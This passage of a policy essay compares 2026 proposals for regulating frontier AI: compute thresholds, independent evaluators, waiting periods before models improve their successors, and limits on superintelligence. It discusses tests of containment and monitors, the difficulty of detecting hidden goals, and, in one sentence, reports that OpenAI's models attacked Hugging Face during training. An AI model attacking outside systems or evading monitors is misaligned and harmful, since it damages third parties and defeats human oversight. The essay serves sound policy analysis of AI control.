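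Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is less strict. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review. The government could block a dangerous model or impose fines that grow with repeated violations.

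Amodei compared compulsory testing to aviation, where aircraft must pass outside tests before carrying passengers, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic's summary has no equivalent of aviation's scale for how much evidence is enough. In October, a leaked draft of Anthropic's proposal for Congress would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures set a minimum size for the harm but don't specify how likely it must be.

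A computing threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after about two years a developer could build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, and the rules would no longer cover that model.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes earlier checks. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

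He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might need such limits, because something far beyond human understanding could also be beyond human control.

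To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces in a text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/8 would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is cheap to measure, but it does not measure danger. Further training might make a model much better at working alone for days without making it any better at predicting text.

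The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

| Proposal | When checks apply | Highest acceptable risk | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety | Development and deployment | A number for each danger, such as 1 in 100,000 | A regulator |
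| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mainly deployment | No "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | The government |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | No "unacceptable risk to the public" | The government |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Each agreed level of capability | Whatever "enough safeguards" allow | Not specified |

Without a number, officials would have to decide what "unacceptable" means in each case. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects these decisions to be contentious because the science of risk assessment is weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he still prefers leaving them to officials over letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

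### Would the rules protect big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make small custom models cannot.

The size thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal address much of the concern about cost. A $10 million testing bill would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget, and a start-up with a $10 million budget would not have to pay it. But people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, so a law that exempts all small models would not protect people from the dangerous ones.

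Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, and says companies can slow down on their own, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He has also called fears about AI "a panic", CBS News reports in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). The race model predicts that a company that slows down voluntarily will lose out to its competitors. Liability works better, but only for harms a company can afford to pay for. At $10 million per life, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate for at most 100,000 deaths, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

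Suspicion of the companies' motives is still reasonable. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and sceptics saw the call as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The best way to judge a proposal from an interested party is to ask whether it would force that party to act against its own interests, as a power to block training would if a government used it.

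### Are the rules strong enough?

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude were enough to put AI beyond anyone's control, the waits would delay that outcome by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres per hour to 85.

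By the same arithmetic, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cause a total delay of 12 to 18 months. In Lifland's model, applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Häggström assumed that all progress stops during each wait, but companies could keep working with their older models and human researchers. Lifland's estimates are very uncertain, and he calls it generous to assume that the rule would cover every improvement. Amodei's rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making several small improvements instead of one large one.

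In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. The proposed delay of two to five months is much shorter, so the agency would probably have to use its power to extend it. The strongest defence of the proposal is that extending a delay under an existing rule should be easier than creating a rule in an emergency.

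Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He also favors a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could enforce the cap without first deciding whether a model is safe.

### Who would do the checking?

Anthropic admits in its June proposal that evaluators still need standards, funding and enough access to frontier models. Few people have the skills for this work, and the companies they would inspect can usually pay them more. An evaluator who hopes for a job at one of those companies may hesitate to delay its next model.

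The June proposal also lets the developer choose its evaluator. If five evaluators each had an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous model, a developer that could try all five and publish only the best result would get an approval 67% of the time. Amodei's later plan is better because it allows only government agencies or evaluators they license to do the mandatory testing. An agency that also assigned the evaluators and collected their fees from the industry would remove most of their incentive to be lenient.

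Embedded evaluators would see much more than outsiders do now, but access is not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. AI evaluators would need a direct route to someone with the power to stop a training run.

### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Lifland's estimates are right, a 60-to-90-day wait would use up less than half of a 12-month lead but could use up most of a six-month one.

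Slower American progress might slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. If so, America's lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, which could give American companies more time for safety work.

None of this would gain the many years that Lifland has in mind. That would take an agreement with China. Judging by the race model, such an agreement would be harder to reach than one between American companies, since the two governments probably have more to fear from each other's success. Both governments would need strong verification and a good deal of trust in it. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

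### What could 60 to 90 days verify?

Extra time helps most with tests that are slow to run. If evaluators ran 10,000 copies of a model at once to measure how often it does something dangerous during a week-long task, they could complete 120,000 runs in 90 days. If nothing went wrong, the 3/N rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 40,000 per run, provided the runs were independent and resembled real use. In 60 days they could get to about 1 in 27,000. Reaching 1 in 100,000 would take 30 weeks for that one task.

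With more time, people can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Testers reportedly needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its incidents. If evaluators are equally likely to find a fault on any day, these are their chances of finding it during the wait.

| Average time to find the fault | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
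|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| Seven months | 6% | 25% | 35% |

Sixty days is long enough to attack a company's containment and check that its monitors work, since METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. A full review of a risk report may take longer. METR published its most thorough review of an Anthropic risk report nearly 12 weeks after the report came out, which is within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

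Neither period would show that a model has no hidden goals, because no existing test can establish this, however long it runs. The wait also would not prevent harm during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

The waiting period would also end automatically after 90 days unless the agency extended it. A company could find no evidence in that time that its new model was safe and still use it to develop the next one on day 91. Under affirmative safety, the company could not use the model until it had persuaded the regulator that the model was safe.
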